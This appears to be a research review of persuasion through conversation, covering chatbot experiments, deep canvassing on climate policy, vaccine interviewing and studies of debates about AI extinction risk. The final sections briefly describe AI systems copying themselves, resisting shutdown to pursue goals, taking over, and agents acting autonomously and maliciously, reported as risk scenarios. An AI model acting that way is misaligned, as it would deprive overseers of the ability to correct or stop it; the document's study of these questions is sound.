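| First | Told the chatbot to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
| First | Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | Told participants that the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | Told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
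| Second | Nothing | 14.6 |
| Second | Replaced the conversation with one tailored message | 11.8 |
| Second | Had the chatbot talk about something unrelated | 1.4 |

Only removing the evidence made a clear difference. Without it, the chatbot still told people that their theory was false, but it used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. In 91 percent of these conversations, its first message asked the participant to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. This version built as much rapport as the original chatbot. Belief fell by 3.8 points. Some of that drop probably had nothing to do with the chatbot, since belief fell by 1.4 points in the second experiment even when the chatbot discussed unrelated subjects such as cats and dogs.

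The chatbot that only informed people kept the evidence but dropped most of the rapport, and it was as effective as the original. When participants explained why they had become less confident in their theory, they also mostly credited the chatbot's facts and logic.

Telling participants that the chatbot would try to change their minds reduced its effect little, if at all. Those who knew moved by 9.1 points instead of 10.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Calling the conversation a debate made no detectable difference either, but this changed only what participants expected. The chatbot may have been as courteous as before, so the result does not show how people would respond to an aggressive opponent.

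These comparisons are less precise than the table suggests. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, which is over half of the original effect. Honesty about the aim could have reduced the effect by a few points without the researchers detecting it. Costello and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that features such as rapport and apparent neutrality are not necessary for a large effect.

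The researchers also checked whether their measure of belief had inflated the effect. Participants usually rated a statement that included their own evidence for the theory, so someone could have lowered their rating after giving up one piece of evidence while still believing the theory. When the researchers left that evidence out of the statement, belief fell by 13.3 points, at least as much as when they included it.

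### Whether it has to be a conversation

A single message written for the individual had about 79 percent of the conversation's effect on conspiracy beliefs (interval 58 to 101 percent). Conversation seemed to matter more on political issues. Hackenburg and colleagues found that it was more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41 percent with one model and 52 percent with another.

That advantage had almost disappeared a month later. In the experiment with a follow-up, the conversation initially moved people by 8.8 points and the message moved them by 6.1. After a month, the effects were 3.2 and 3.0 points. Both estimates are uncertain, but the short message seems to have had nearly as much lasting effect as the nine-minute conversation.

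Sending a friend a well-chosen article may therefore achieve much of what a conversation would, if the friend reads it. But outside a paid survey, people are more likely to hear out a friend than to finish an article they did not ask for.

### Beliefs about facts and attitudes toward groups

The two studies by Costello, Pennycook and Rand seem to support a simple division, in which evidence changes beliefs about facts and stories change attitudes toward people. In their immigration study, done with a fourth researcher, exchanges of stories predicted change and exchanges of information did not. In their study of conspiracy theories, the reverse was true. The same three researchers worked on both studies, so their own bias toward stories or facts is unlikely to explain the difference.

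The division also makes psychological sense. Someone who thinks the moon landing was faked because the flag seemed to wave has given a reason, and the chatbot can explain that a rod along the top held the flag out. Someone who feels cold toward immigrants may have no particular false belief to correct. This account also fits the 2018 canvass, in which arguments had a clear effect only when combined with stories.

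But the two chatbot studies produced different kinds of evidence, since the finding about facts comes from random assignment and the finding about stories comes from patterns in transcripts. The stories in the two studies also differed in relevance. A story about an immigrant who cannot afford college is directly relevant to tuition policy, while a story about the grief of a victim's family is not evidence of who planned an attack. The conspiracy experiment shows that irrelevant stories don't replace evidence, but it did not test a relevant one, such as an engineer's account of working on the moon landing.

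Policy views don't fit this division well. The 707 issues in the British study included asylum, refugees and border control, and information was the best strategy on average, though some issues may have been exceptions. On in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants, the chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of less than a minute of a person making the case. Most of those chatbots were not instructed to tell stories. An argument can evidently change people's minds about a policy that benefits a group, at least for a few minutes.

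Perhaps information changes what people think the government should do, while stories change how warmly they regard a group. The British experiments measured only agreement with policy statements, so they cannot show whether this is true. The 2018 canvass is evidence against it, because its arguments without stories failed to change policy views as well. However, that script was short, and the surveys came days or months later.

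To find out, researchers would have to have the same chatbot use relevant stories in some conversations and equally long factual information in others. They would need to test this on both a disputed fact and an attitude toward a group, and survey people again weeks later. None of these experiments used this design.

Beliefs about AI catastrophe risk would be a hard case for this division. Whether people could lose control of advanced AI is a question of fact, which suggests using evidence, but it is largely about the future, and experts disagree about the answer. The chatbot in the conspiracy experiments could draw on decades of investigation that mostly pointed one way, and it was arguing against a claim rather than for one. Its success shows that people respond to strong evidence, but not how they respond when the evidence is mixed.

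### From machine speakers to human ones

Chatbots differ from people most clearly in how many facts they can produce. Under the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Hardly anyone could match that on a subject chosen by the other person, as in the conspiracy study, where participants chose their own theories. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might be similarly effective "if they could supply comparable evidence".

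That condition is easier to meet for someone who talks about one subject and can prepare. Encouragingly, the shorter conversations in *Just the Facts* had half the words and about a third fewer claims, yet belief fell by at least as much. The British results suggest that more claims persuade more, but people may need only a few good answers to their own reasons.

Chatbots are at a disadvantage when telling personal stories. The storytelling prompt instructed the chatbot to begin with a personal story about someone it had recently spoken to online. A canvasser who describes a friend has met that friend, and the voter can ask about him. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may also see AI as less empathic, and they caution that their results do not show these strategies to be less effective in general.

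Chatbots have more facts than human speakers but worse stories, and both differences favor information in experiments with chatbots. Information's advantage over stories should therefore be smaller when people do the talking, and stories may even work better. The size of this bias is unknown because none of these experiments had human canvassers follow the same eight prompts.

Whether people think they are talking to a human or an AI seems to matter less. *Just the Facts* cites a 2025 study by Esther Boissin and others in which participants who believed they were talking to a human expert gave up about as much of their conspiracy belief as those who knew it was an AI. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but the effect was still large among those who trusted it little. An AI wrote the replies in both cases, so the study shows that the AI label is not essential, but it does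 not show that a person could have written the replies.

Differences in measurement also make chatbots look more effective than canvassers. In most of these experiments, people answered the key question in the same survey, minutes after the conversation, and it was about the exact claim the chatbot had argued for. In the canvassing trials, the survey was separate from the visit. When the British researchers measured again after a month, 36 to 42 percent of the chatbot's effect remained. A 10-point effect at the end of a chat is therefore not comparable with an effect measured months after a canvasser's visit, and someone planning a conversation should not expect a 10-point change.

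## Conversations about climate change and vaccines

The canvassing trials on immigrants and transgender people concerned attitudes toward groups of people. Disagreements about climate change and vaccines are mostly about a risk, so they are a better guide to what nonjudgmental conversation can do when the topic isn't a group of people. Organizers in British Columbia have adapted deep canvassing to climate policy. Doctors and midwives use a related method, motivational interviewing, with parents who are unsure about vaccines. Some of the vaccine studies are randomized trials, but most of the climate evidence comes from one organization's own records.

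### A climate script for a smelter town

Trail is a town of about 8,000 people on the Columbia River, with a large smelter at its center. From 2015 the West Kootenay EcoSociety, an environmental group now called Neighbours United, asked local governments in the region to commit to 100 percent renewable energy. Bluedot Living, a sustainability magazine, reports that several towns agreed, but that petitions and public meetings failed in Trail, where many people felt they had to choose between the environment and jobs. The group's director, Montana Burgess, heard about deep canvassing on a podcast and decided to try it.

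Writing a script that worked took about a year. According to Clean50's *Changing the Energy Conversation*, the group had help from Yale's program on climate communication and from the New Conversation Initiative, which also advised several of the American campaigns. Renewable energy was too technical a topic to open with on the doorstep, and the words "climate change" divided people at once, so the canvassers settled on saying that they had come to talk about pollution and waste. They asked what people loved about Trail, and heard about hiking, fishing and forests. They then brought up a time when residents had come together to deal with a threat to the town's environment, and presented renewable energy as another chance to do so. The conversations lasted 10 to 25 minutes, according to NDC Partnership's *Changing the Climate and Energy Conversation*.

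Personal stories about climate change are scarce, so the Trail script asks about a place instead of a person. Like the compassion question in the immigration script, the memory of the earlier threat gives people an experience of their own to connect with the policy.

But the script hardly covers the risk itself. A resident could go from a 4 to an 8 on renewable energy without becoming any more worried about the climate. The same is true of a Calgary conversation reported by the Canadian news outlet Future of Good. In 2023, Joshua Workman, a volunteer canvassing against tax breaks for oil and gas companies, met a man who had helped block the Alberta–Montana border to protest COVID restrictions. Workman told him about canceling a trip to pay off credit card debt. Both felt it was unfair for oil and gas executives to make millions while their workers struggled, and the man signed the petition.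 Burgess told the outlet that you can change someone's mind about a specific policy but can't make them support all climate action.

### What "40 percent" measures

Canvassers in Trail spoke with 1,181 people, about 15 percent of the population, between February 2020 and March 2022. They counted 264 whose views had moved significantly, or about 3 percent of the population. Future of Good also reported that "over 40 per cent of citizens" in Trail increased their support for renewable energy, which cannot be true of the town as a whole.

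Neighbours United's own claim in *Changing the Climate and Energy Conversation* is narrower, because the 40.1 percent is a share of only the people "who could change their minds". That group had about 658 people (264 divided by 0.401). It probably excludes people who already strongly supported the policy, but the report refers readers to a separate playbook for the definition. The table adds two simpler percentages and covers a second campaign, in Cranbrook, where canvassers asked people to support ending provincial tax breaks for oil and gas companies.

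| | Trail | Cranbrook |
|---|---|---|
| People canvassers spoke with | 1,181 | 661 |
| Full conversations | 796 | 413 |
| People who signed | 506 | 217 |
| People who moved significantly | 264 | 66 |
| Reported persuasion rate | 40.1% | 37.3% |
| Moved, as a share of full conversations | 33% | 16% |
| Moved, as a share of everyone spoken with | 22% | 10% |

The two reported rates are nearly equal, but canvassers in Trail moved more than twice as large a share of the people they spoke with as canvassers in Cranbrook did. The reported rates don't show this difference because they include only people counted as able to move, and Cranbrook had only about 177 of them.

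All these figures come from ratings that people reported to the canvasser during the conversation. Such ratings are weak evidence of a lasting change, as Nancy's showed. Neighbours United acknowledges that it had no control group, and its report doesn't include a later survey of opinion or the number of people who became less supportive. If some people's ratings rise and others' fall for no particular reason, counting only the increases will produce a positive persuasion rate even when average support has not changed.

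Future of Good compares the 40 percent with a usual figure of about 10 percent, which it attributes to Kalla, and concludes that Trail was remarkably successful. But the two figures may not measure the same thing, because researchers in the field experiments subtracted any change in the placebo group and included existing supporters in the average.

The organization did contact people again, though not to ask for their views. In May 2023 it invited everyone it could reach by email or mail to a community discussion in their town. Nine people came. Seven of them had rated their support at 9 or 10, and none had changed their minds during a canvass. The absence of people who had changed their minds could be due to chance, since they made up only 18 percent of everyone canvassed. If they were as likely to attend as anyone else, a group of nine would include none of them about one time in six.

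### Why the council voted yes

On April 25, 2022, Trail's council voted unanimously to move to 100 percent renewable energy by 2050. The canvass may well have contributed, since years of ordinary organizing in the region had not won Trail over. However, The Energy Mix reports that Trail was the 13th community in the Kootenays to make this commitment. Future of Good describes the Trail campaign as the first deep canvass on an environmental issue anywhere, so the other twelve must have committed without one. The council could also see that its neighbors had made the same promise, and the deadline was 28 years away.

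The canvass could also have influenced the council without changing anyone's mind, because going door to door for two years is a good way to find existing supporters, whatever script canvassers use. They collected 506 signatures in a town of 8,000, which any councilor would notice. At most 264 of the signers had shifted their views significantly, so at least 242 had not.

A randomized trial could have distinguished between these explanations. The two campaigns reached 1,842 people, almost exactly as many as canvassers reached in the four-city experiment on attitudes toward transgender people. With a placebo conversation and surveys before and after, that could have been enough to detect an effect of ordinary size. But no such trial of deep canvassing on climate change appears to exist.

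The closest study to a deep canvass on climate beliefs is *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026), in which research assistants had brief doorstep conversations with 158 people in the United States, reading from a script about the scientific consensus on climate change. The researchers found a shift in beliefs, as the title indicates. The experiment is relevant because it dealt with beliefs about the climate rather than a local policy, but it was small and tested a message rather than an exchange of stories. If the researchers divided the participants into two equal groups, the margin of error would be about 0.3 standard deviations before any adjustment, which is several times the effect of a typical deep canvass.

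### Motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing is a counseling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change. Therapists first used it to treat substance abuse, and health workers have since applied it to diet, weight and other behavior. Fasce, Mustață and colleagues (2025), in *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing*, describe four steps for a conversation about vaccines:

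1. Build trust, so that the patient can talk about vaccines without fear of judgment.
2. Find out what matters most to the patient.
3. Ask permission to give information, give what bears on the patient's concern, and ask what the patient makes of it.
4. Make clear that the decision belongs to the patient.

Throughout the conversation, the interviewer listens for anything the patient says in favor of vaccination and encourages the patient to say more about it. For example, if a mother who is worried about side effects mentions a cousin who nearly died of measles, the interviewer would ask about the cousin.

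Like deep canvassing, motivational interviewing begins with open questions and relies on people to persuade themselves. But a canvasser tells a story and argues for a policy, while an interviewer normally does neither. The interviewer is also usually a health professional, and the conversation leads to a decision that the patient has to make soon.

### Interviews in maternity wards

Most of the best-known studies took place in Quebec, where counselors talked to parents in the days after a birth. *A postpartum vaccination promotion intervention using motivational interviewing techniques* (Gagneur, Lemaître and colleagues, 2018) compared 1,140 infants whose parents had an interview to 1,249 infants whose parents did not. Vaccination coverage in the public health registry was 3.2 percentage points higher in the interview group at three months, 4.9 points higher at five months and 7.3 points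 higher at seven months.

These are actual vaccinations, but the researchers did not randomly assign mothers to the interview. The review *Psychological mechanisms and interventions directed at vaccination attitudes* describes the comparison group in a longer-term study of the same program as mothers whom the researchers had screened out or who had not consented. Mothers who turn down a talk about vaccines may well be less likely to vaccinate, so the difference could have appeared even if the interviews had no effect.

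A larger project in four Quebec maternity wards used random assignment. In *Promoting vaccination in maternity wards*, Gagneur, Battista and colleagues (2019) reported lower hesitancy and stronger intentions to vaccinate after the interviews, but only for the parents who were interviewed. The protocol, *Promoting vaccination in the province of Québec*, included a comparison of vaccination coverage at age three and gave March 2019 as the trial's expected end date. The researchers do not seem to have published that comparison.

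A French trial shows why a before-and-after result is not enough. In *A postpartum intervention for vaccination promotion by midwives using motivational interviews* (2023), Verger, Cogordan and colleagues randomly assigned 733 mothers in two hospitals to either an interview of 10 to 30 minutes or a four-page leaflet. The mothers answered questions about vaccines before and after, and 80 percent answered both sets on the same day.

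| | Interview | Leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitancy before (0–100) | 34.8 | 33.2 |
| Hesitancy after | 23.4 | 27.6 |
| Intention to vaccinate before (1–10) | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| Intention to vaccinate after | 9.0 | 8.8 |

Hesitancy fell by 11.4 points after the interview and by 5.5 points after the leaflet, which the researchers had expected to have little or no effect. So roughly half of the change would probably have happened without the interview. Verger and colleagues estimated the interview's net effect at 5.8 points, or about 0.28 standard deviations. The Trail campaign had no leaflet group, so nobody knows how much of its 40 percent was due to the campaign.

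The net gain of 0.6 points in intention is less convincing. The interview group happened to start less sure than the leaflet group, and a group that starts low by chance tends to move back toward the average. After the interviews, the two groups were only 0.2 points apart.

The interviews reduced hesitancy most among the mothers who were initially most hesitant, by a net 9.9 points, compared with 2.3 points among the least hesitant. This is encouraging, but some mothers may have wanted to please the midwife, who had spent up to half an hour with them shortly before they answered the questionnaire. Verger and colleagues mention an effect of the same size in preliminary results at seven months, but don't give the data. They did not measure vaccinations because France requires nearly all of these vaccines for daycare and school, which left little room for coverage to rise.

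The trial also can't show which part of the interview mattered. The midwives listened and used what they heard to choose information from a 66-page guide, while the leaflet gave everyone the same facts. The benefit could have come from the listening, the better-chosen information or the extra time.

### From intentions to vaccinations

Opel, Robinson and colleagues (2025) did examine vaccination records in a large American trial, reported in *Tiered Clinician Vaccine Communication Strategy to Improve Childhood Vaccine Uptake*. They randomly assigned 24 pediatric clinics in Washington State and Colorado either to carry on as usual or to have their clinicians trained in a two-part approach. The trained clinicians were to open with a statement such as "Sara is due for 2 shots today" and switch to motivational interviewing if a parent objected. The researchers followed 937 children whose parents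 had negative attitudes toward vaccines.

In observational studies, parents voiced less resistance when clinicians opened by assuming that the child would be vaccinated than when they asked how the parent felt about it. Opening with that assumption is nearly the reverse of a deep canvass, which starts by asking what the person thinks. An open question invites people to state an objection they might otherwise have kept to themselves, which is useful to someone who has time to discuss it but perhaps not to a doctor with many patients waiting.

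Training the clinicians made no clear difference. By 19 months, 22 percent of the children in the trained clinics had received every vaccine on time, compared with 18 percent in the others. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.69 to 3.04. Starting from 18 percent, that interval corresponds to an on-time vaccination rate of between about 13 and 40 percent, so the trial could not rule out a large benefit.

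A trial with 937 children sounds more precise than that. The trouble is that children at the same clinic tended to have similar vaccination records, so each additional child told the researchers less than a child from a new clinic would have. A standard formula gives the number of independent children that such a sample is worth:

effective sample = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

Here N is the number of children, m is the average number per clinic and ICC (the intraclass correlation) measures how alike children at the same clinic are. Opel and colleagues had planned for an ICC of 0.02 but found 0.09. With an average of 39 children per clinic, the 937 children provided only about as much information as 212 independently sampled children would have. The researchers calculated that they would have needed 62 clinics.

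In Washington alone, the odds of being fully vaccinated on time were about two and a half times as high in the trained clinics, a statistically significant result. In Colorado, the estimated odds were slightly lower in the trained clinics. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the gap between the two estimates could be due to chance, so the results don't establish that the approach works in one state and not the other. The pandemic also prevented them from filming visits as planned, so they don't know how many clinicians used the method properly.

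Opel and colleagues point to an earlier randomized trial in which similar training increased vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV) among adolescents. They suggest that such gains may have come mainly from parents who had no negative attitude to overcome. The French results suggest instead that the most hesitant parents change the most. The findings may differ because hesitant parents have more room to improve on a questionnaire but are still the least likely to bring their child in on vaccination day.

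There is less evidence about adults deciding for themselves, especially about vaccines that have become a political issue. According to *Mobile Health–Based Motivational Interviewing to Promote SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination in Rural Adults*, a protocol for a pilot trial, it is unknown whether the method reduces hesitancy among underserved rural Americans.

### Affirming a concern and correcting the error

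The empathetic refutational interview gives a doctor a direct way to tell a patient that something is false, which motivational interviewing lacks. In its four steps, the doctor draws out the patient's concern, affirms what is reasonable in it, explains why the specific claim is wrong, and then gives the facts about the vaccine.

The second and third steps depend on what the method's developers call attitude roots, which are the fears, beliefs and loyalties that make a false claim appealing. Suppose a patient says drug companies hide the harms of vaccines to protect their profits. The doctor might agree that it makes sense to ask who profits from a medicine and then explain that researchers with no stake in the vaccine also monitor its safety. The patient can then give up the claim while remaining suspicious of drug companies.

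*The Empathetic Refutational Interview to tackle vaccine misconceptions* (Holford, Schmid, Fasce and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports four online experiments that tested the steps. The 2,545 participants, most of them negative or undecided about vaccination, judged simulated exchanges between a doctor and a patient. Hesitant participants found the doctor more trustworthy and more compelling when the correction came with empathy. These are opinions about a doctor in a scenario, and as in the research on listening, people can like a speaker more without changing their minds. Fasce and colleagues note that corrections without empathy have also shown promise in changing beliefs, although patients were less satisfied with the conversation.

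Fasce and colleagues then tried both methods in real consultations in southwestern Romania. Ten family doctors trained in the empathetic refutational interview, ten in motivational interviewing, and ten had no training. The doctors talked with 334 patients who were hesitant about the HPV or flu vaccine.

Patients of the trained doctors became more positive about vaccines than patients of doctors without the training, but they had also started out more hesitant. After the researchers adjusted for this and for differences between individual doctors, neither method had a statistically significant effect on attitudes. Willingness to get vaccinated was 0.50 standard deviations higher with the empathetic refutational interview (p = 0.023) and 0.38 higher with motivational interviewing (p = 0.07). More patients also reported booking an appointment, by 28 percent with the first method and 34 percent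 with the second, but only the second increase was statistically significant.

The effects on willingness are large by the standards of canvassing, but the study was not randomized. Doctors chose their own group, supposedly according to which day they were free, and those who gave up a weekend day for training may have been keener than the rest. Doctors were also supposed to invite the first ten eligible patients who were hesitant, but one who was trained in the empathetic refutational interview told the researchers, "I have also chosen who to talk to", and explained that it was harder to get through to less educated patients.

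Half of the patients in the control group booked an appointment, although they had been unwilling or unsure and their doctors had no special training. Doctors in all three groups said their patients were pleased to have so much time to talk. A long conversation with a familiar doctor may therefore account for much of the effect under any method. To test this, the researchers would have needed another group of patients who had no extra consultation.

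Training can also make professionals more confident without making them more persuasive. *Piloting short empathetic refutational interview modules in clinical training* (Holford, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 61 British health workers to an hour of training in either the empathetic refutational interview or ordinary communication. Confidence rose in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The study did not measure any effect on patients.

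### A near decision and a distant harm

Vaccination suits this kind of conversation better than climate change does. A parent has to decide within weeks, the choice directly affects their own child, and most parents already have a reason to say yes that an interviewer can draw out. Researchers can then look up whether the child was vaccinated. Even with these advantages, there is much stronger randomized evidence that the conversations change what parents say soon afterward than that they change whether children get vaccinated.

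Climate change harms billions of people, and one resident of Trail can do almost nothing to change it. The canvassers therefore made a small request, asking residents to sign their names in support of a local commitment. Many did, but a signature is a poor measure of belief in a distant danger, and the same would be true of a petition about AI.

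## What has been measured in conversations about AI risk

No randomized trial of deep canvassing on AI risk appears to exist. Researchers and campaigners have studied other conversations about AI risk, from eight weeks of organized debate between forecasters to a few minutes with a chatbot. None of these studies compared participants with similar people who had talked about something else, so the results show how much participants' answers changed but are weak evidence of what caused the change.

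### Eight weeks of argument between forecasters

The most intensive of these conversations grew out of a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Specialists and superforecasters (generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events) spent four months discussing threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

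Perhaps the participants had not had time to absorb the arguments, as the blogger Scott Alexander suggested after the results came out in July 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a closer exchange that the institute had already held among 22 people in April and May of that year. Eleven were skeptics, including nine superforecasters who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The other eleven were concerned about AI. Most of them were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well, and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had suggested many of them.

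Over eight weeks, the participants argued on an online forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two had to summarize each other's views before looking for the sources of their disagreement. Moderators steered most of the calls and stepped in when the forum became combative. The skeptics also received a reading list and had three one-hour sessions with AI risk experts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, as long as 480 ten-minute canvassing conversations, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

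The debates resembled deep canvassing in their civility and careful listening, but they lacked personal stories. The participants had also agreed to weeks of debate, so their responses don't show how a stranger at the door would react. Still, if patient, respectful discussion were enough to bring informed people together on AI risk, some sign of it should have appeared in these debates.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

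| Estimated chance by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |

Each group's median estimate moved toward the other's by a fifth of its starting value, but in percentage points almost all of the movement was on the concerned side. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one increase that only corrected a typo. The skeptics' mean fell slightly even though their median rose, so these results don't clearly show that they became more worried.

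Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the skeptics' arguments don't seem to explain most of these changes. Three of the six credited events outside the project. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than these participants had expected. One of the three went from 60 percent to 30, partly for this reason. A fourth participant had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and a fifth gave no explanation. Only the sixth gave a reason that sounds like a point from a debate, a better understanding of how often other species have gone extinct since humans arose.

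### What divided the two sides

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the skeptics and the concerned participants had misunderstood each other, since each side could summarize the other's arguments well. The two sides also agreed about how capable AI would become. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent.

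The concerned participants and the skeptics disagreed about what would happen next and how fast. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Their estimates were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low well-being. The concerned group put the probability at 40 percent and the skeptics put it at 30 percent.

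Part of the gap came from starting assumptions that had little to do with AI. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. They were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, which the skeptics considered a poor guide to the future.

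The project was also a search for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. It turned up about 250 candidates, but the best of them promised little. A consistent forecaster's estimate has to satisfy

current estimate = P × (estimate if the event happens) + (1 − P) × (estimate if it does not)

where P is the chance of the event. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant at 25 percent who sees a 20 percent chance of a development that would lower the estimate to 6.2 percent. If the development does not occur, the estimate must rise to 29.7 percent, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. The most likely result is therefore a change of less than five points. News that would transform someone's view is usually news they don't expect.

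One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. In its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute adds that both groups would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. It thinks the more likely reason is that a trusted colleague's change of mind signals new information, though conformity could also play a part.

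Many of the skeptics did not think the risk was negligible. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another participant thought a 1 percent chance that AI kills 60 percent of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance. People with very different estimates can therefore support the same law, so a canvasser may succeed in winning support for a law even where trying to raise someone's estimate would fail.

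The study is weaker evidence about informed people in general than its 80 hours suggest. The researchers chose skeptics whose estimates were still below 1 percent in a tournament that had already exposed them to the arguments, so they were probably unusually hard to persuade. With eleven people on each side, one or two can also change a median noticeably.

### What has happened since 2023

The skeptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous AI would change their estimates more than theory had. Some may now exist. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) refers to recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. It also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Given this evidence, a skeptic could reasonably either raise their estimate of the risk or wait for more evidence.

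Some experts have become more alarmed. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) says the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His warning is only an anecdote, but as in 2023, events seem to be changing informed people's estimates at least as much as debate is.

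AI has also advanced faster than either side of the 2022 tournament expected. The superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts predicted 2030. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites work from 2025 in which AI systems were already good enough to win one. But Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux. Someone who doubts that a powerful AI would want to kill everyone, or be able to, has no obvious reason to change their mind because AI is good at mathematics. The researchers would have to ask the same 22 people again to learn how much the last three years have changed their views.

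### An hour at Harvard

Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of an event they both took part in. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then talked with him for about 35 minutes. Kestin drew out Soares's case but also raised objections, such as that language models trained on human writing may be better at understanding human values. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

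About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered an anonymous survey both before and after. They estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. Each person chose one of seven ranges, and the researchers calculated averages from the midpoints.

The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer. The people who had known the least about the subject changed their estimates the most.

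| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favor of an upward shift. It compares two explanations of the 35 changed answers. In one, each change had a 29 in 35 chance of being upward, the proportion that the researchers observed. In the other, up and down were equally likely:

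likelihood ratio = (29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ / (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,700

So the direction of the change was almost certainly not due to chance, but the ratio doesn't show what caused it. The ratio would be the same if people had moved up only because they knew what the speaker hoped to see.

There is a serious possibility that people at the Harvard event answered to please the organizers, who ran the survey as part of the event and so made its connection to the talk obvious. Anonymous answers reduce this pressure, as Kestin and Soares note, but don't remove it. The canvassing trials hid the connection and compared people with a placebo group. The Harvard event did neither, and its second survey came straight after the discussion.

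Nobody surveyed the audience again later, either. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up their British chatbot conversations after a month, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained. If the same share of the Harvard shift lasted, the 6.4 points would have shrunk to about 2.5. That is only a guess, because an hour in a lecture hall may have a more lasting effect than nine minutes of text.

The audience was also unusually worried about AI before Soares spoke. In the first survey, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The audience's median estimate of the risk was around 50 percent. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 5 percent on a similar question that did not assume companies would be unimpeded. Forty people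 answered the first survey but not the second. If they were less impressed than those who answered both, the results overstate the effect on the audience.

The ranges make individual changes difficult to interpret. A move from 59 to 61 percent counts as a rise of 20 points, while a move from 41 to 59 counts as no change. These errors partly cancel out when averaged over many people, but in a group of 15, two or three people near a boundary could noticeably change the average.

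Confidence also rose, with the largest increase, 0.80 on a five-point scale, among people who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares take this as further evidence that people really updated their beliefs. They may be right, but an hour with one persuasive speaker could make newcomers more confident whether or not he was right.

### Newcomers and informed skeptics

Noah C. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement around AI safety, has had many conversations about AI risk with friends and family. He came to believe that most doubters have never understood the case for AI risk, rather than disagreeing with it. Some told him that people always predict disaster from new technology and are always wrong. He answered that no law of physics guarantees human survival, and that nuclear weapons have not destroyed us partly because people took the danger seriously. Others said that a machine has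 no desires, so he explained that a system pursuing an assigned goal might resist being switched off, because it can't reach the goal if it is off. He thought these answers often helped, and that citing worried experts helped less reliably.

The Harvard results seem to support him, since newcomers changed their views the most. The 2023 forecasters seem to contradict him, because the skeptics could state the other side's case well and still rejected it. Both findings can hold for different people. An answer to an objection may persuade someone hearing it for the first time, but it won't persuade someone who has already weighed it for weeks and found it unconvincing.

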